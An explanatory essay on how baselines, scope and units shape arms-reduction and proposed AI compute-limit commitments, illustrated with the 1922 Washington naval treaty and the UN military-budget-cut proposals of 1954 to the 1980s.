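# Choosing the baseline for arms-reduction and AI compute-limit commitments

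## What a baseline is and how it decides compliance

A baseline is the starting figure against which the parties to an agreement measure a promised reduction or limit. If a government promises to cut its weapons by a fifth, the number it can keep depends on whether the baseline is the largest arsenal it ever had, the arsenal it has on the day it signs, or the arsenal it was going to build. Arms-control negotiators have argued over such choices for decades. The same problem arises in proposals to limit the computing power that companies and countries devote to artificial intelligence (AI), although no such limit between rival states is known to be in force.

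Take an invented state that once held 1,000 weapons, holds 700 now and plans to hold 900. It promises a 20 per cent cut.

| Starting figure | Baseline | Weapons allowed after the cut | Effect on the present 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest level ever held | 1,000 | 800 | room to grow by 100 |
| Level held now | 700 | 560 | 140 to eliminate |
| Level planned | 900 | 720 | room to grow by 20 |

The figure of 1,000 is a peak baseline, and the figure of 700 is a current-level baseline. Only the current-level baseline requires the state to reduce its arsenal. Under either of the others, the state can add weapons and still truthfully announce a 20 per cent cut.

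### Date, scope and unit

The baseline date is the day or period for which the parties take the starting count. Suppose they agree to use the current level but set the count for a year after signature. The state can carry out its building plan in the meantime, reach 900 weapons, and then cut by 20 per cent to 720, which is 20 more than it had when it signed. A late baseline date therefore gives every party a reason to build more weapons before the count.

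A count taken on a single day can also be unrepresentative without anyone manipulating it. Governments that set greenhouse gas targets face the same problem, and GHG Protocol's *Mitigation Goal Standard*, an accounting rulebook for such targets, advises them to avoid years with unusually high or low emissions and to average several years where emissions fluctuate. If the invented state's last three yearly counts were 1,000, 850 and 700, the average would be 850, and a 20 per cent cut would leave it with 680. It would then have to eliminate only 20 weapons, compared with 140 if the baseline were its latest count of 700.

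Scope determines which items, places and owners count. Suppose that 100 of the 700 weapons are in storage and the agreement covers only those with active units. The baseline is then 600 and the limit 480. If the state eliminates 120 active weapons and keeps the 100 in storage, it complies with 580 weapons in total. GHG Protocol requires governments to report what percentage of their total emissions a target covers. The equivalent figure here, 600 out of 700 or about 86 per cent, would at least show the other parties how much of the arsenal the agreement does not cover.

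The unit matters whenever the items differ in power. Suppose 500 of the state's 700 weapons are light and 200 are heavy, and one heavy weapon is worth three light ones. If the promise is a 20 per cent cut in the number of weapons, the state must scrap 140, and it will naturally choose light ones. Its total strength then falls from 1,100 light-weapon equivalents to 960, about 13 per cent. If the parties had written the promise in equivalents, the limit would be 880, and the state could meet it by scrapping 74 heavy weapons and keeping the other 626 weapons.

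AI agreements would need units of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "compute" as shorthand for computational resources; here it means the processing power used to train and run AI models. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which a US government commission prepared for Congress, defines training as the process by which a model learns to perform tasks from very large sets of data. Inference is the use of the trained model on new data, for instance to answer a customer's question. Both run mostly on specialised chips, which differ a good deal in speed.

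Analysts therefore convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this for its public database *AI Chip Sales* by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations (calculations on numbers stored in eight binary digits) by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 chip scores about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A limit on the number of chips would allow an owner to replace every H100 with a TPUv7 and more than double its peak capacity. Epoch AI calls the converted unit an imperfect proxy, because performance in use can differ from the specification, and choosing a different number format can change the ratio between two chips, though it usually makes little difference.

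Defining the scope is as awkward for compute as for weapons. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the computing power that leading developers use, which differs from what they own because some work mainly on capacity rented from other companies. The baseline for such a developer would be much lower if it counted the computing power the developer owns rather than what it uses.

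### Three forms of promise

A percentage cut is a promise to end a stated percentage below the baseline. A ceiling is a maximum, such as 560 weapons, that does not depend on the baseline. When everyone agrees on the baseline, the two are interchangeable. A 20 per cent cut from 700 weapons, for example, sets the same limit as a ceiling of 560. GHG Protocol likewise notes that a government can restate most emission targets in another form. The two forms differ when the baseline is in doubt or a party can alter it, because a wrong baseline changes the limit under a percentage cut but not under a ceiling.

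Even with a ceiling, the parties need a starting count to work out how many weapons each must get rid of. A party's reduction liability, the number it must get rid of, is its declared holdings minus its ceiling. A party that declares 700 weapons and has a ceiling of 560 has a liability of 140.

A share cap limits something to a percentage of a total that may change. The invented state might promise to keep no more than 40 per cent of its weapons at forward bases. With 700 weapons, the cap allows 280 there. If the state builds up to 900, the cap allows 360, so it can add 80 weapons at those bases without breaking the agreement. The closest equivalent in climate policy is the intensity target, which limits emissions per unit of economic output. GHG Protocol points out that it may be hard to tell from such a target whether total emissions will rise or fall. In AI, for example, *Pacing AI via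 Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) considers a 15 per cent cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable.

Share caps suit cases where the parties accept that the total will grow and care mainly about its composition. They work poorly for limiting an absolute quantity unless the agreement also limits the total.

### Moving weapons out of the count

An off-budget transfer moves spending, weapons or compute out of the counted category while the owner keeps it. For example, if an agreement covers only weapons west of a river, a state that moves 140 of its 700 weapons from the west bank to the east lowers its count by 140 but still owns all 700.

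If the state moves 140 weapons across the river after the count, the baseline stays at 700 and the limit at 560. The state then has 560 weapons west of the river, so it meets its 20 per cent cut without destroying any. It can bring the other 140 back if the agreement lapses.

Suppose a state with 700 weapons moves 140 of them across the river before the count, as the Soviet Union did with tanks ahead of a treaty count in 1990. It then declares only 560. Under a ceiling of 560, it has nothing to eliminate. Under a 20 per cent cut, its limit drops to 448, so it must eliminate 112 weapons instead of 140 and keeps 588, including the 140 across the river. The early transfer removes the whole obligation under the ceiling but only a fifth of it under the percentage cut.

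When a party prefers to transfer weapons depends on what the agreement tests. If inspectors check only how many weapons remain inside the area, a transfer after the baseline count works. If the agreement lists the declared weapons and requires proof that the party has destroyed its full liability, such a transfer gains nothing, because the 140 weapons are already on the list. The party then has to move them before the count, so the period to watch is the months between the first serious negotiations and the baseline date. An earlier baseline date would remove much of the temptation, provided that reliable records exist for that date. A wider scope would remove more of it. GHG Protocol recommends the same remedy for what climate accountants call leakage, where a measure that lowers emissions inside a target's boundary raises them outside it.

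### Gaining by a false count

Most agreements begin with a declaration, a party's own statement of what it holds, which others then check. *Verifying Baseline Declarations of Nuclear Warheads and Materials*, a 2014 study from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a baseline declaration as an initial statement of the quantity of accountable items, against which others can later measure progress. The party that writes it knows the true figure and has an interest in the result. Whether it would want to overstate or understate the figure depends on the form of the promise.

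Under a ceiling, a state gains by declaring too few weapons. If it holds 700, declares 560 and hides the other 140, its reduction liability under a ceiling of 560 is zero. Each hidden weapon is one fewer that it has to eliminate. Declaring too many would hurt the state, since a declaration of 800 would create a liability of 240, and meeting it would leave the state with 460 weapons, 100 fewer than the ceiling allows.

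Under a percentage cut, a state gains by declaring more weapons than it has. If the cut is 20 percent and a state with 700 weapons declares 800, its limit becomes 640 and it needs to scrap only 60. An honest declaration would have set the limit at 560, which is 80 lower.

Hiding stock pays under a percentage cut too, though less, and only if nobody ever finds it. If the state declares 600 and conceals 100, the limit is 480. It eliminates 120 weapons in public and keeps 480 plus the hidden 100, which makes 580, or 20 more than the honest 560. (The total is the same as in the earlier case of the 100 stored weapons. A lawful exclusion from scope and a successful concealment have the same arithmetic.)

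Let *H* be a party's true holdings and *p* the fraction it promises to cut. An honest party keeps (1 − *p*)*H*. A party that overstates its holdings by *x* may keep (1 − *p*)(*H* + *x*), a gain of (1 − *p*)*x*. A party that hides *h* keeps (1 − *p*)(*H* − *h*) + *h*, a gain of *ph*. Under a 20 per cent cut, a party therefore gains four times as much by declaring a weapon that doesn't exist as by hiding a real one. This advantage shrinks as the cut deepens, until the two gains are equal at 50 per cent and hiding gains more above that.

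These sums leave out the chance of getting caught, which differs between the two. If a state overstates its stockpile, inspectors visiting the declared sites will find only 700 of the 800 weapons unless the state presents dummies or shows the same weapons at two places. Two of NTI's requirements for checking warheads address these tricks. Inspectors must establish that an item is what the declaration calls it, and they must identify each item uniquely so that nobody can count it twice or swap it for a fake. Proof of destruction is another safeguard. If a state that declares 800 weapons must destroy 160 real ones in front of witnesses, it ends with 540, fewer than if it had declared honestly.

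Hidden stock is a harder problem because inspectors may visit the declared sites and find everything in order. NTI therefore distinguishes between a declaration that is correct and one that is also complete, and treats the search for undeclared items as a separate task. States have relied largely on intelligence to find such items, sometimes combined with a right to inspect suspicious places at short notice.

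### A true figure and the right figure

Disputes about baselines often confuse whether the starting figure is true with whether it is the right figure to use. The peak of 1,000 may be true. Inspectors could confirm every weapon in the state's archives, and the promise based on that peak would still permit an arsenal of 800, which is 100 more than the state has. In the case of the 800 declared under a current-level baseline, the parties chose a sensible kind of figure, but one of them lied about it. Better inspection can correct that kind of error. If the baseline was badly chosen, the parties have to negotiate a new one, and accusing a state of cheating will not help.

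None of these figures is neutral. Suppose the state has a rival that also peaked at 1,000 weapons and still has them all. A 20 per cent cut from current levels leaves the rival with 800 and the state, which had already given up 300, with 560. The state can fairly complain that this penalises it for disarming early and encourages others to wait. Peak baselines would allow both sides 800, but the rival can fairly object that it would have to scrap 200 weapons while the state could build 100. A common ceiling rewards neither history, but at 560 the rival would have to eliminate 440 weapons and the state 140, and the rival may refuse to sign. A current-level baseline seems the better default where the purpose is to have fewer weapons than today, because it is the only one of the three in the table that guarantees a reduction. The percentages can then be set to give visible credit for earlier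 cuts.

The planned figure of 900 is the most troublesome because it is hard to say what would make it true. If the state would have built up to 900, a limit of 720 prevents 180 weapons. But inspectors cannot count weapons that nobody has built, and a government that expects a percentage cut from its plan has a strong incentive to write a larger plan. A plan for 1,100 would give it a limit of 880. GHG Protocol raises the same problem with targets set against projected emissions, since it may be difficult to determine whether the projection was too high. It suggests that governments consider restating such targets as a cut from a past year or as a fixed level. Parties that use a projection anyway must also decide whether to update it. If they fix the baseline at signature, the limit stays at 720. If they recalculate it as circumstances change, revising the plan down to 800 lowers the limit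 to 640, and revising it up to 1,000 raises the limit to 800.

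## Battleships built and half-built: the Washington naval limits of 1922

Besides the weapons it has and the weapons it plans, a state may have some it has started but not finished. Battleships took years to build, so a large navy usually had several under construction. In 1921 the three strongest navies had to decide how much to count a half-built ship before they could agree on limits.

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, proposed naval limits on 12 November 1921, at the opening of a conference in Washington. Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), the US Senate's print of the opening speeches, contains his full plan. The United States, Britain and Japan would build no capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers, the largest gun-armed warships) for at least ten years. They would scrap those under construction and many older ones. The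 remaining fleets would reflect "existing naval strength", which Hughes measured by the combined weight, or tonnage, of each country's capital ships, including the work already done on unfinished ones.

The Spectator (1921) reported that when replacements eventually began, the plan would allow Britain and the United States up to 500,000 tons each and Japan 300,000, the 5:5:3 ratio.

### Half credit for half a ship

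A ship 50 per cent complete counted as half a ship, according to a newspaper dispatch of 19 November in the National Library of New Zealand's *The Naval Ratio*. The tonnages in the American plan show how much depended on that rule. In the table below, each navy's finished ships are the ones Hughes wanted it to keep plus the older ones he wanted it to scrap. The totals for the ships to be kept come from Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. The *Mutsu* was a new Japanese battleship whose status was disputed.

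| What counts | Britain (tons) | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | US as % of Britain | Japan as % of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished ships, without the *Mutsu* | 1,015,825 | 728,390 | 459,528 | 72 | 63 |
| Finished ships, with the *Mutsu* | 1,015,825 | 728,390 | 493,328 | 72 | 68 |
| Finished ships plus half the unfinished tonnage | 1,101,825 | 1,037,390 | 604,078 | 94 | 58 |
| Finished ships plus all the unfinished tonnage | 1,187,825 | 1,346,390 | 748,628 | 113 | 56 |

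The American claim to equality with Britain depended on counting unfinished ships. On finished ships alone, the United States was well behind. With half credit for the 618,000 tons under construction in its yards, it was nearly level, and it was slightly ahead if Britain's four new ships, on which work had hardly begun, were left out.

The same rule lowered Japan's figure. Even 58 per cent overstates its relative strength, because two of its seven unfinished ships had no keel yet, while some American ones were more than 80 per cent complete. According to another copy of the dispatch, also at the National Library of New Zealand, Japan's existing strength was nearer 50 than 60 per cent of the American or British figure, and the proposed ratio was generous.

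The Spectator reported that Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, who led the Japanese delegation, accepted the plan in principle but wanted changes to the use of tonnage as a measure of strength. He then asked for a ratio of 70 per cent. According to Warships Research (2016), a naval history blog, he told Hughes and Arthur Balfour, the chief British delegate, that Japan's safety required it. He did not base this argument on a count of ships, but a count of finished ships that included the *Mutsu* would have given Japan a ratio within about two percentage points of the one he wanted. According to a report in Papers Past, American experts would not change the ratio.

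Hughes wanted to scrap almost everything unfinished, so a Japanese admiral could fairly ask why ships that would never sail should determine the size of his fleet. The United States could fairly answer that it had already spent 330 million dollars on them and could finish them if there were no agreement. Partial credit seems the better rule where real work has gone into a ship, since otherwise a state gets nothing for stopping early.

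Navy General Board, a naval history site, describes a consensus among historians that Britain formalised the orders for its four new ships a few weeks before the conference, purely as bargaining counters, and that the Treasury never intended to fund them. Hughes nevertheless listed them among Britain's sacrifices at their full completed weight of 172,000 tons. If the parties give credit for unfinished items, including chips on order and data centres under construction, they should tie it to physical progress that others can see.

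### Was the Mutsu finished?

Hughes put the *Mutsu* among the ships to scrap and described it as "launched", meaning only that its hull was afloat. Japanese newspapers replied that the navy had already taken the ship into service. In their view it belonged with the *California*, a new American battleship that the plan spared.

Japan seems to have been right that the *Mutsu* was already complete. In February 1921 the British government told Parliament that it expected the ship to be finished around the middle of the year (Hansard, 1921). WW2DB, a reference site on the Second World War, says the *Mutsu* joined the Sasebo Naval District on 24 October, 19 days before Hughes spoke. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, also dates the commissioning to a few weeks before the conference. It adds that Japanese schoolchildren had given money towards the ship, so scrapping it would have been hard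 to explain at home.

If the *Mutsu* was finished, a rule about unfinished ships did not apply to it. But the Americans had a second objection that did not depend on the completion date. Under Hughes's plan, each navy would keep one recently completed capital ship: the British *Hood*, the American *Maryland* and the Japanese *Nagato*. With the *Mutsu*, Japan would have two ships of the latest design, which drew on the lessons of Jutland, the British–German naval battle of 1916. Tonnage does not measure how good a ship's design is. The delegates called this quality "efficiency" and had to bargain over it ship by ship.

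### Five new ships instead of one

By 30 November the talks were deadlocked. Japan then accepted the 60 per cent ratio without conditions, according to a correspondent's report in Papers Past, while Kato pleaded to keep the *Mutsu*. Japan also obtained a freeze on new fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. When U.S. State Department officials later searched the conference minutes for the origin of that clause, they found a private talk between Balfour and Kato on 1 December. The freeze partly addressed the safety concern behind Japan's demand for 70 per cent.

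Hughes, Balfour and Kato met on 12, 13 and 14 December. According to Navy General Board's account, which draws on the minutes, Hughes warned that if Japan kept the *Mutsu*, the United States and Britain would both have to build. He proposed to finish two American battleships. Balfour objected that Britain had nothing comparable, because its designers had drawn up the *Hood* before Jutland and only altered it afterwards. He asked for two ships of the new British design. Hughes would accept two ships of no more than 35,000 tons each. He at first wanted Britain to scrap the battlecruiser *Tiger* as well as the four older battleships Balfour offered, but they settled on the four battleships.

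The final terms are in the treaty of 6 February 1922, as printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in the Foreign Relations of the United States series.

| | Gains | Gives up in return | Fleet after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | *Mutsu* | *Settsu* | 10 ships, 301,320 tons |
| United States | *Colorado* and *West Virginia*, to be completed | *North Dakota*, *Delaware* | 18 ships, 525,850 tons |
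| Britain | two new ships of up to 35,000 tons each | *Thunderer*, *King George V*, *Ajax*, *Centurion* | 20 ships, 558,950 tons |

Keeping one Japanese battleship thus added four to the other two fleets. The British government had been ready to build none. Austen Chamberlain told the House of Commons in May 1922 that once Japan insisted on the *Mutsu* and the Americans on two ships of their own, Britain had no alternative but to build if it was to preserve the ratios (Hansard, 1922).

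The negotiators then raised the ceilings to fit. Britain and the United States were each allowed 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, each an increase of 5 per cent, which kept the ratio at 5:5:3. France and Italy were each allowed 175,000. These limits applied to replacement tonnage, so the fleets did not match the ratio at first. Japan's 301,320 tons were 57 per cent of the American total, and Britain's tonnage was 6 per cent above it. The navies would have reached the ratio only as they retired old ships, ending with 15 capital ships each for Britain and the United States and nine for Japan. Under the treaty's timetable, which ibiblio reproduces, the *Mutsu* was to be retired in 1942.

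### A common ton

A limit set in tons requires a common way of measuring ships, but the navies measured them differently. The official American statement of 15 December, in the National Library of New Zealand's *Smaller Navies*, gave the size of the two new British ships as 35,000 "legend" tons by British measurement, or 37,000 tons by American measurement.

For new ships, the negotiators therefore defined "standard displacement", measured in British tons of 2,240 pounds. This is the weight of a ship that is complete, fully manned and ready for sea, with its ammunition, stores and provisions on board but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Because the definition excluded fuel, a navy planning to cross the Pacific did not use up its tonnage allowance on the oil for the voyage.

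The new unit did not apply to ships already in service, which kept their national ratings, so the starting fleets and the limits on their successors were in different units. In November the American plan had put the 22 British ships at 604,450 tons. The treaty lists 22 ships, 21 of them the same, at 580,450 tons. Britain's baseline had fallen by 24,000 tons, roughly the weight of a battleship, and the exchange of one ship for another of similar size accounts for little of the difference.

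The definition of standard displacement also did not guarantee honest figures, because the treaty provided for no inspectors. Each power had to tell the others the standard displacement of every new capital ship and aircraft carrier, along with its length, beam and draught. A rival's naval architects could use those dimensions to judge whether the reported weight was plausible.

The treaty also let owners add up to 3,000 tons to an existing capital ship for protection against aircraft and submarines. According to Military Wiki's *Nagato-class battleship*, the *Mutsu* and its sister ship grew from 32,200 tons standard when built to 38,510 by 1944, an increase of 6,310 tons, or more than twice what the treaty permitted. The treaty had lapsed at the end of 1936, so the 1944 figure alone does not prove a violation, but it does show how far a ship could outgrow the tonnage its owner first listed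 for it.

Despite these faults, tonnage was a fair guide to the balance between the American and Japanese battle fleets. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* compares the fleets by the weight of shells they could fire. By the early 1930s the American fleet had about 173 per cent of Japan's firepower, so Japan had about 58 per cent of America's, close to the 60 per cent set by the treaty's tonnage ratio.

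### What the limits cut, and where building went

The size of the reduction depends on whether the baseline includes unfinished ships. Hughes's original plan removed 31 per cent of finished American tonnage, 35 per cent of Japanese and 40 per cent of British, leaving out the *Mutsu*. When ships under construction are included, the cuts were 63, 60 and 49 per cent respectively. The United States gave up the smallest share on the first baseline and the largest on the second. The bargain over the *Mutsu* changed these proportions only slightly.

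Either way the cuts were real, and the treaty had strict rules for scrapping. Within six months of its entry into force, owners had to make the surplus ships incapable of fighting by removing their guns, ammunition and fire-control instruments, among other things. They had eighteen months to finish disposing of each ship by sinking it, breaking it up or, in a few cases, turning it into a target.

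Each power could convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, provided it stayed within a separate limit on total carrier tonnage. That limit was 135,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 81,000 for Japan, up from 80,000 and 48,000 in Hughes's plan.

The treaty restricted cruisers, the next size of warship down, even less. Hughes had proposed a joint ceiling for cruisers, destroyers and the larger ships that led destroyer flotillas of 450,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 270,000 for Japan. Britain refused once the conference had failed to abolish submarines, because it wanted enough cruisers to deal with them, according to the New Zealand delegate's report at the National Library of New Zealand. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but not how many a navy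 could build.

Navies built cruisers up to the limit. In 1927 Time described a new kind of "super-cruiser" that resulted from those two figures and cost about $10 million. Britain had 14, Japan four, France three and Italy two, while the United States had two under construction. Before a conference in Geneva that summer, Papers Past's *American Proposals* reported that the Americans hoped to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to smaller ships. British and American delegates agreed on 450,000 tons of cruisers, a figure Hughes had once meant to cover destroyers as well. According to Time, they could not agree on how to divide it between large and small ships, and the conference failed. Cruisers had no overall tonnage limit until the London Naval Treaty of 1930.

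The ratio itself did not last much longer. At the next naval conference, Japan demanded the same upper limit for all three powers. According to a 1936 American statement in the ibiblio archive, equal fleets would make Japan superior in practice because the other powers had more to defend. When the other powers refused to negotiate on the basis of a common limit, Japan walked out.

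## Ten per cent off military budgets: the United Nations proposals, 1954 to the 1980s

The Washington treaty limited battleships, and the navies put their money into cruisers. A limit on total military spending seems to leave no such gap, because a government pays for its ships, soldiers and laboratories out of the same funds. According to the United Nations' *Reduction of Military Budgets* (1977), written by government budget experts, the main attraction of a spending limit was that it could reach everything that adds to military power, including research that improves weapons without increasing their number.

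The Soviet Union promoted the idea more persistently than anyone else. In *Soviet Proposals for International Reduction of Military Budgets* (1977), Becker, an economist at the American research institute RAND, counted more than 20 Soviet proposals in the two decades from 1948. His list lets readers follow the baseline from one proposal to the next.

### A base year that kept moving

Britain suggested in May 1954 that a freeze on military spending could be among the first steps of a disarmament programme. On 11 June, Britain and France proposed capping spending at its calendar-year 1953 level. The same day, the Soviet Union proposed a cut of at least a third, and then changed its baseline several times.

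| Soviet proposal | Limit | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| June 1954 | cut of at least one third within a year | 1953–54 |
| September 1954 | cut in two stages | calendar year 1953 |
| March 1955 | same terms as June 1954 | 1955 |
| March 1956 | cut of up to 15 per cent | the previous year |
| September 1961 | ceiling during talks on complete disarmament | appropriations as of 1 January 1961 |
| September 1973 | cut of 10 per cent in the next financial year | 1973 |

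The Korean War ended in July 1953, so military spending that year was close to its peak in the countries that had fought in it. American defence spending fell by about a fifth over the next two years. Suppose a country spent 100 in 1953 and 80 in 1955. A cut of one third from the 1953 level would leave it with 67, which is 13 less than it spent in 1955, while the same cut from the 1955 level would leave it with 53, which is 27 less. The Soviet proposal of March 1955 changed only the baseline year, but for such a country this doubled the reduction.

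The 1956 formula, a cut of 15 per cent from the previous year's budget, had no fixed baseline. If the parties repeated the cut every year, a budget of 100 would fall to 85, then 72, then 61. If they made it only once, the budget could return to 100 the year after. The 1973 proposal also left open whether the cut was to happen every year, and Mali's delegate asked about this during the debate.

In 1961 the Soviet Union chose a baseline date more than eight months in the past, so no country could still raise its spending to get a higher baseline. Both superpowers had raised their military budgets that summer, and a ceiling at the January level would have cancelled those increases.

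The 1973 baseline also left governments little room for a build-up, because Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, made the proposal in September, when they had already adopted their budgets for the year and spent much of the money. "1973" was still ambiguous, because the Soviet financial year began in January, the British one in April and the American one in July.

### Cuts by mutual example

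The two superpowers once cut their budgets in parallel. At the end of 1963, the Soviet Union lowered its published defence budget from 13.9 billion roubles for that year to 13.3 billion for 1964, a cut of about 4 per cent. The United States announced a reduction of its own. Each government compared its new budget with its previous one rather than with a common baseline.

At the disarmament talks in Geneva the following spring, Soviet delegates presented this as a "mutual example" for other states to follow while the committee drafted a general agreement to cut budgets by 10 to 15 per cent. They stressed that the governments had decided for themselves which items to reduce.

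The example is weak evidence that such cuts can work without inspection. According to Becker, the two governments coordinated the reductions, but the cuts were small and both sides apparently already intended to make them for other reasons. A government gives up nothing by announcing a cut it already planned. Outsiders also had only the Soviet total to judge by, and they widely suspected that it omitted a great deal of spending.

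### Resolution 3093

Earlier Soviet attempts to get a budget cut through the UN General Assembly had failed. In 1958 the Assembly rejected a proposal that four major powers cut their military budgets by 10 to 15 per cent, with 39 votes against, 10 in favour and 32 abstentions, according to a history by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2019).

The Assembly adopted the 1973 proposal on 7 December as resolution 3093 A, by 83 votes to 2 with 38 abstentions. The resolution asked the five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States) to set their next annual military budgets 10 per cent below those of 1973. It also asked them to give a tenth of the savings to developing countries.

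Of the five states that were supposed to cut their budgets, only the Soviet Union supported the resolution. The other four also declined to join the special committee that was to distribute the money, and the committee never formally met.

The developing countries stood to receive a modest sum. In the record of the UN General Assembly's *2180th Plenary Meeting* (1973), a delegate calculated that their share, a tenth of the proposed 10 per cent cut, came to 1 per cent of the five powers' military budgets. Other states could have checked this payment because it would have gone into a common fund, but a government could have paid it without cutting its forces at all.

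The choice of states was also open to question. UN experts had found in 1971 that six countries accounted for four-fifths of the world's military spending in the 1960s. Five were the permanent members of the Security Council. The sixth, West Germany, had no permanent seat, so the resolution did not cover it.

Mexico feared that the Soviet proposal would lead nowhere and introduced a companion text, resolution 3093 B, which the Assembly adopted the same day by 93 votes to 2 with 26 abstentions. In it, the Assembly asked the secretary-general for an expert study that would also cover other states with major economic and military potential.

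### Unequal forces and an unknown quantity

British ministers objected that the starting figures were unclear. Hansard (1977) records the government telling Parliament that the resolution ignored differences in how states calculated their military budgets, and that some states published too little information. Sir Donald Maitland had been blunter in the Assembly in 1973, when he spoke of "arbitrary and unverifiable deductions from an unknown quantity".

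The United States had raised a related problem in Geneva in 1964. Soviet delegates used "military budgets" and "military expenditures" interchangeably, although a budget is what a government plans to spend and expenditure is what it actually spends. The American delegate thought that in some countries the two might differ by enough to ruin any balanced reduction.

According to UNODA, the Soviet Union tried to avoid the problem of comparing military budgets by using percentages. If every state cuts its own budget by a tenth, it need not matter whether they all count pensions or what the rouble is worth in dollars. This is reasonable, but it assumes that each state keeps the same definition of its military budget from year to year, and that the definition covers most of its military spending. Other governments could not check either assumption without access to the state's accounts.

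China objected to the percentages themselves. If one power spends 100 and another spends 10, a 10 per cent cut leaves them with 90 and 9. The gap narrows from 90 to 81, but the stronger power still spends ten times as much as the weaker. The Chinese delegate asked how anyone could talk of equal reductions between such unequal powers, and accused Moscow of ulterior motives. Sri Lanka, Mauritius and Pakistan made the same objection in milder terms.

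In 1964 the Soviet delegate argued that equal percentage cuts would not upset the balance between states of roughly equal strength, and added that small states might cut by a different amount. By that reasoning, China had a good case against the 1973 proposal, which applied one percentage to five states of very unequal strength.

The Soviet Union argued mainly that a budget cut was the simplest kind of disarmament. It would need no long technical negotiation about weapons, and no state would have to reveal how it had organised its defences. Each would be "master in his own house", free to choose which forces to cut.

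Becker drew the opposite conclusion. A limit on spending requires more information from the parties than a limit on weapons. Satellites and other remote sensing, which diplomats call "national technical means", can photograph missile silos but cannot provide most of the information needed to check spending. A government may well find it easier to promise a budget cut than to scrap its missiles, but the cut is much harder for rivals to check.

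Soviet diplomats accepted financial inspection in principle. Their 1962 draft treaty on general and complete disarmament would have given international inspectors unimpeded access to the records of central financial offices. But according to Becker, Moscow refused such terms except as part of complete disarmament. Inspectors would therefore have had much weaker checks on a 10 per cent cut than on the abolition of all armed forces, even though a government could hide a missed cut far more easily than a surviving army.

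### How spending leaves a defence budget

When a limit applies to money, a government can move spending off the military budget just by changing the accounts. Suppose a defence ministry spends 1,000 million: 400 on pay and running costs, 350 on weapons, 120 on research, 80 on pensions and 50 on border troops. The government promises a 10 per cent cut, so the limit is 900 million.

First, the science ministry takes over the funding of research laboratories that cost 60 million a year. The scientists and their projects stay the same, but the defence budget falls to 940 million.

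Next, the industry ministry pays the weapons factories a subsidy of 40 million, and in return they charge the army 40 million less for the same weapons. The defence budget is now 900 million, and the government has kept its promise without giving up any weapons.

The government then moves the pensions to the welfare ministry and the border troops to the interior ministry. The defence budget drops to 770 million, which leaves 130 million to spend on new weapons. If the government spends it all, its military spending rises from 1,000 million to 1,130 million, while the defence ministry still reports a 10 per cent cut.

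Mali's delegate described this danger to the UN General Assembly in 1973. He said that universities and private companies carried out military research, and that published budgets generally showed only a small part of military spending. A state might therefore give up part of its known budget without changing its arms policy. He still supported the resolution, hoping it would encourage a desirable trend.

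Spending can also fall outside the defence budget for innocent reasons. When UN experts asked governments in 1977 what a common definition of military spending should cover, the governments disagreed in good faith on several points. The United States has a separate coast guard and acknowledged that some of the coast guard's spending might count as military. Australia had no coast guard, so its navy did that work, and the government wanted to exclude the cost. A defence budget could therefore include coastal patrols in one country but not in another.

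The same two governments also disagreed about pensions. The United States wanted to exclude them because they pay for past service. Australia replied that the promise of a pension helps recruit and keep soldiers today. Either rule would work for a percentage cut if a state applied it to both the baseline year and the year of the cut. The danger is that a state could change the rule between the two years. An AI company could similarly meet a share cap by booking compute under another heading.

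### What Moscow published and what it spent

The Soviet government had hidden most of its military spending long before anyone could have measured a baseline. In the late 1980s it published an annual defence budget of 20.2 billion roubles. On 30 May 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev told the new Soviet parliament that the true figure for that year was 77.3 billion. Nikolai Ryzhkov, the prime minister, gave a breakdown a week later.

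| Soviet military spending, 1989 | Billion roubles |
|---|---|
| Upkeep of the armed forces | 20.2 |
| Weapons and equipment | 32.6 |
| Research and development | 15.3 |
| Construction | 4.6 |
| Pensions | 2.3 |
| Other | 2.3 |
| Total | 77.3 |

The old published budget equalled the first line alone. A 10 per cent cut in it would have saved 2 billion roubles, or 2.6 per cent of the new total. The government could have offset the cut entirely by raising the other five lines by 3.5 per cent. Under the 1973 proposal, a state with accounts like these could have complied fully with its terms with little effect on its total military spending.

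More generally, if a state publishes a fraction *s* of its military spending and cuts the published part by a fraction *p*, its total falls by only *ps*, even if it moves no spending out of the published part afterwards. Britain and the United States published far more detail, so for them *s* was much closer to one. The same 10 per cent cut would therefore have taken a larger share of their total spending. This was a more practical form of inequality than the one China complained of.

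Outside estimates came closer to the truth than the published budget, but they were too uncertain to serve as a baseline for checking a 10 per cent cut. In 1976 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) roughly doubled its estimate of Soviet defence spending in roubles because it had concluded that Soviet weapons cost much more to make than it had assumed.

The size of Soviet defence spending remained in dispute even after the Soviet Union disclosed a figure of 77.3 billion roubles in 1989. The CIA estimated that the country spent 15 to 17 per cent of its national output on defence in the 1980s, which implied a total well above the disclosed figure. Such gaps can arise partly because each side counts different things as military, and partly because each puts different prices on the same weapons.

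### Inflation, set prices and exchange rates

If a state spent 100 in 1973, promised a 10 per cent cut and then had 10 per cent inflation, its budget of 90 would buy only what 82 had bought the year before, a real cut of 18 per cent. If the parties adjusted the baseline for inflation, the limit would be 99, and the state could keep its promise by spending almost as much money as before. Resolution 3093 A did not specify whether the cut was in nominal or real terms. This mattered because the industrial economies had high inflation in the years that followed.

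Prices were a different problem in the Soviet Union because the state set them. A government that sets the price of a tank can lower it by 10 per cent, buy the same number of tanks and report a smaller procurement budget. The factory then makes a loss, which another ministry covers. This is another form of the industry subsidy in the earlier example, and the defence accounts alone would not show it.

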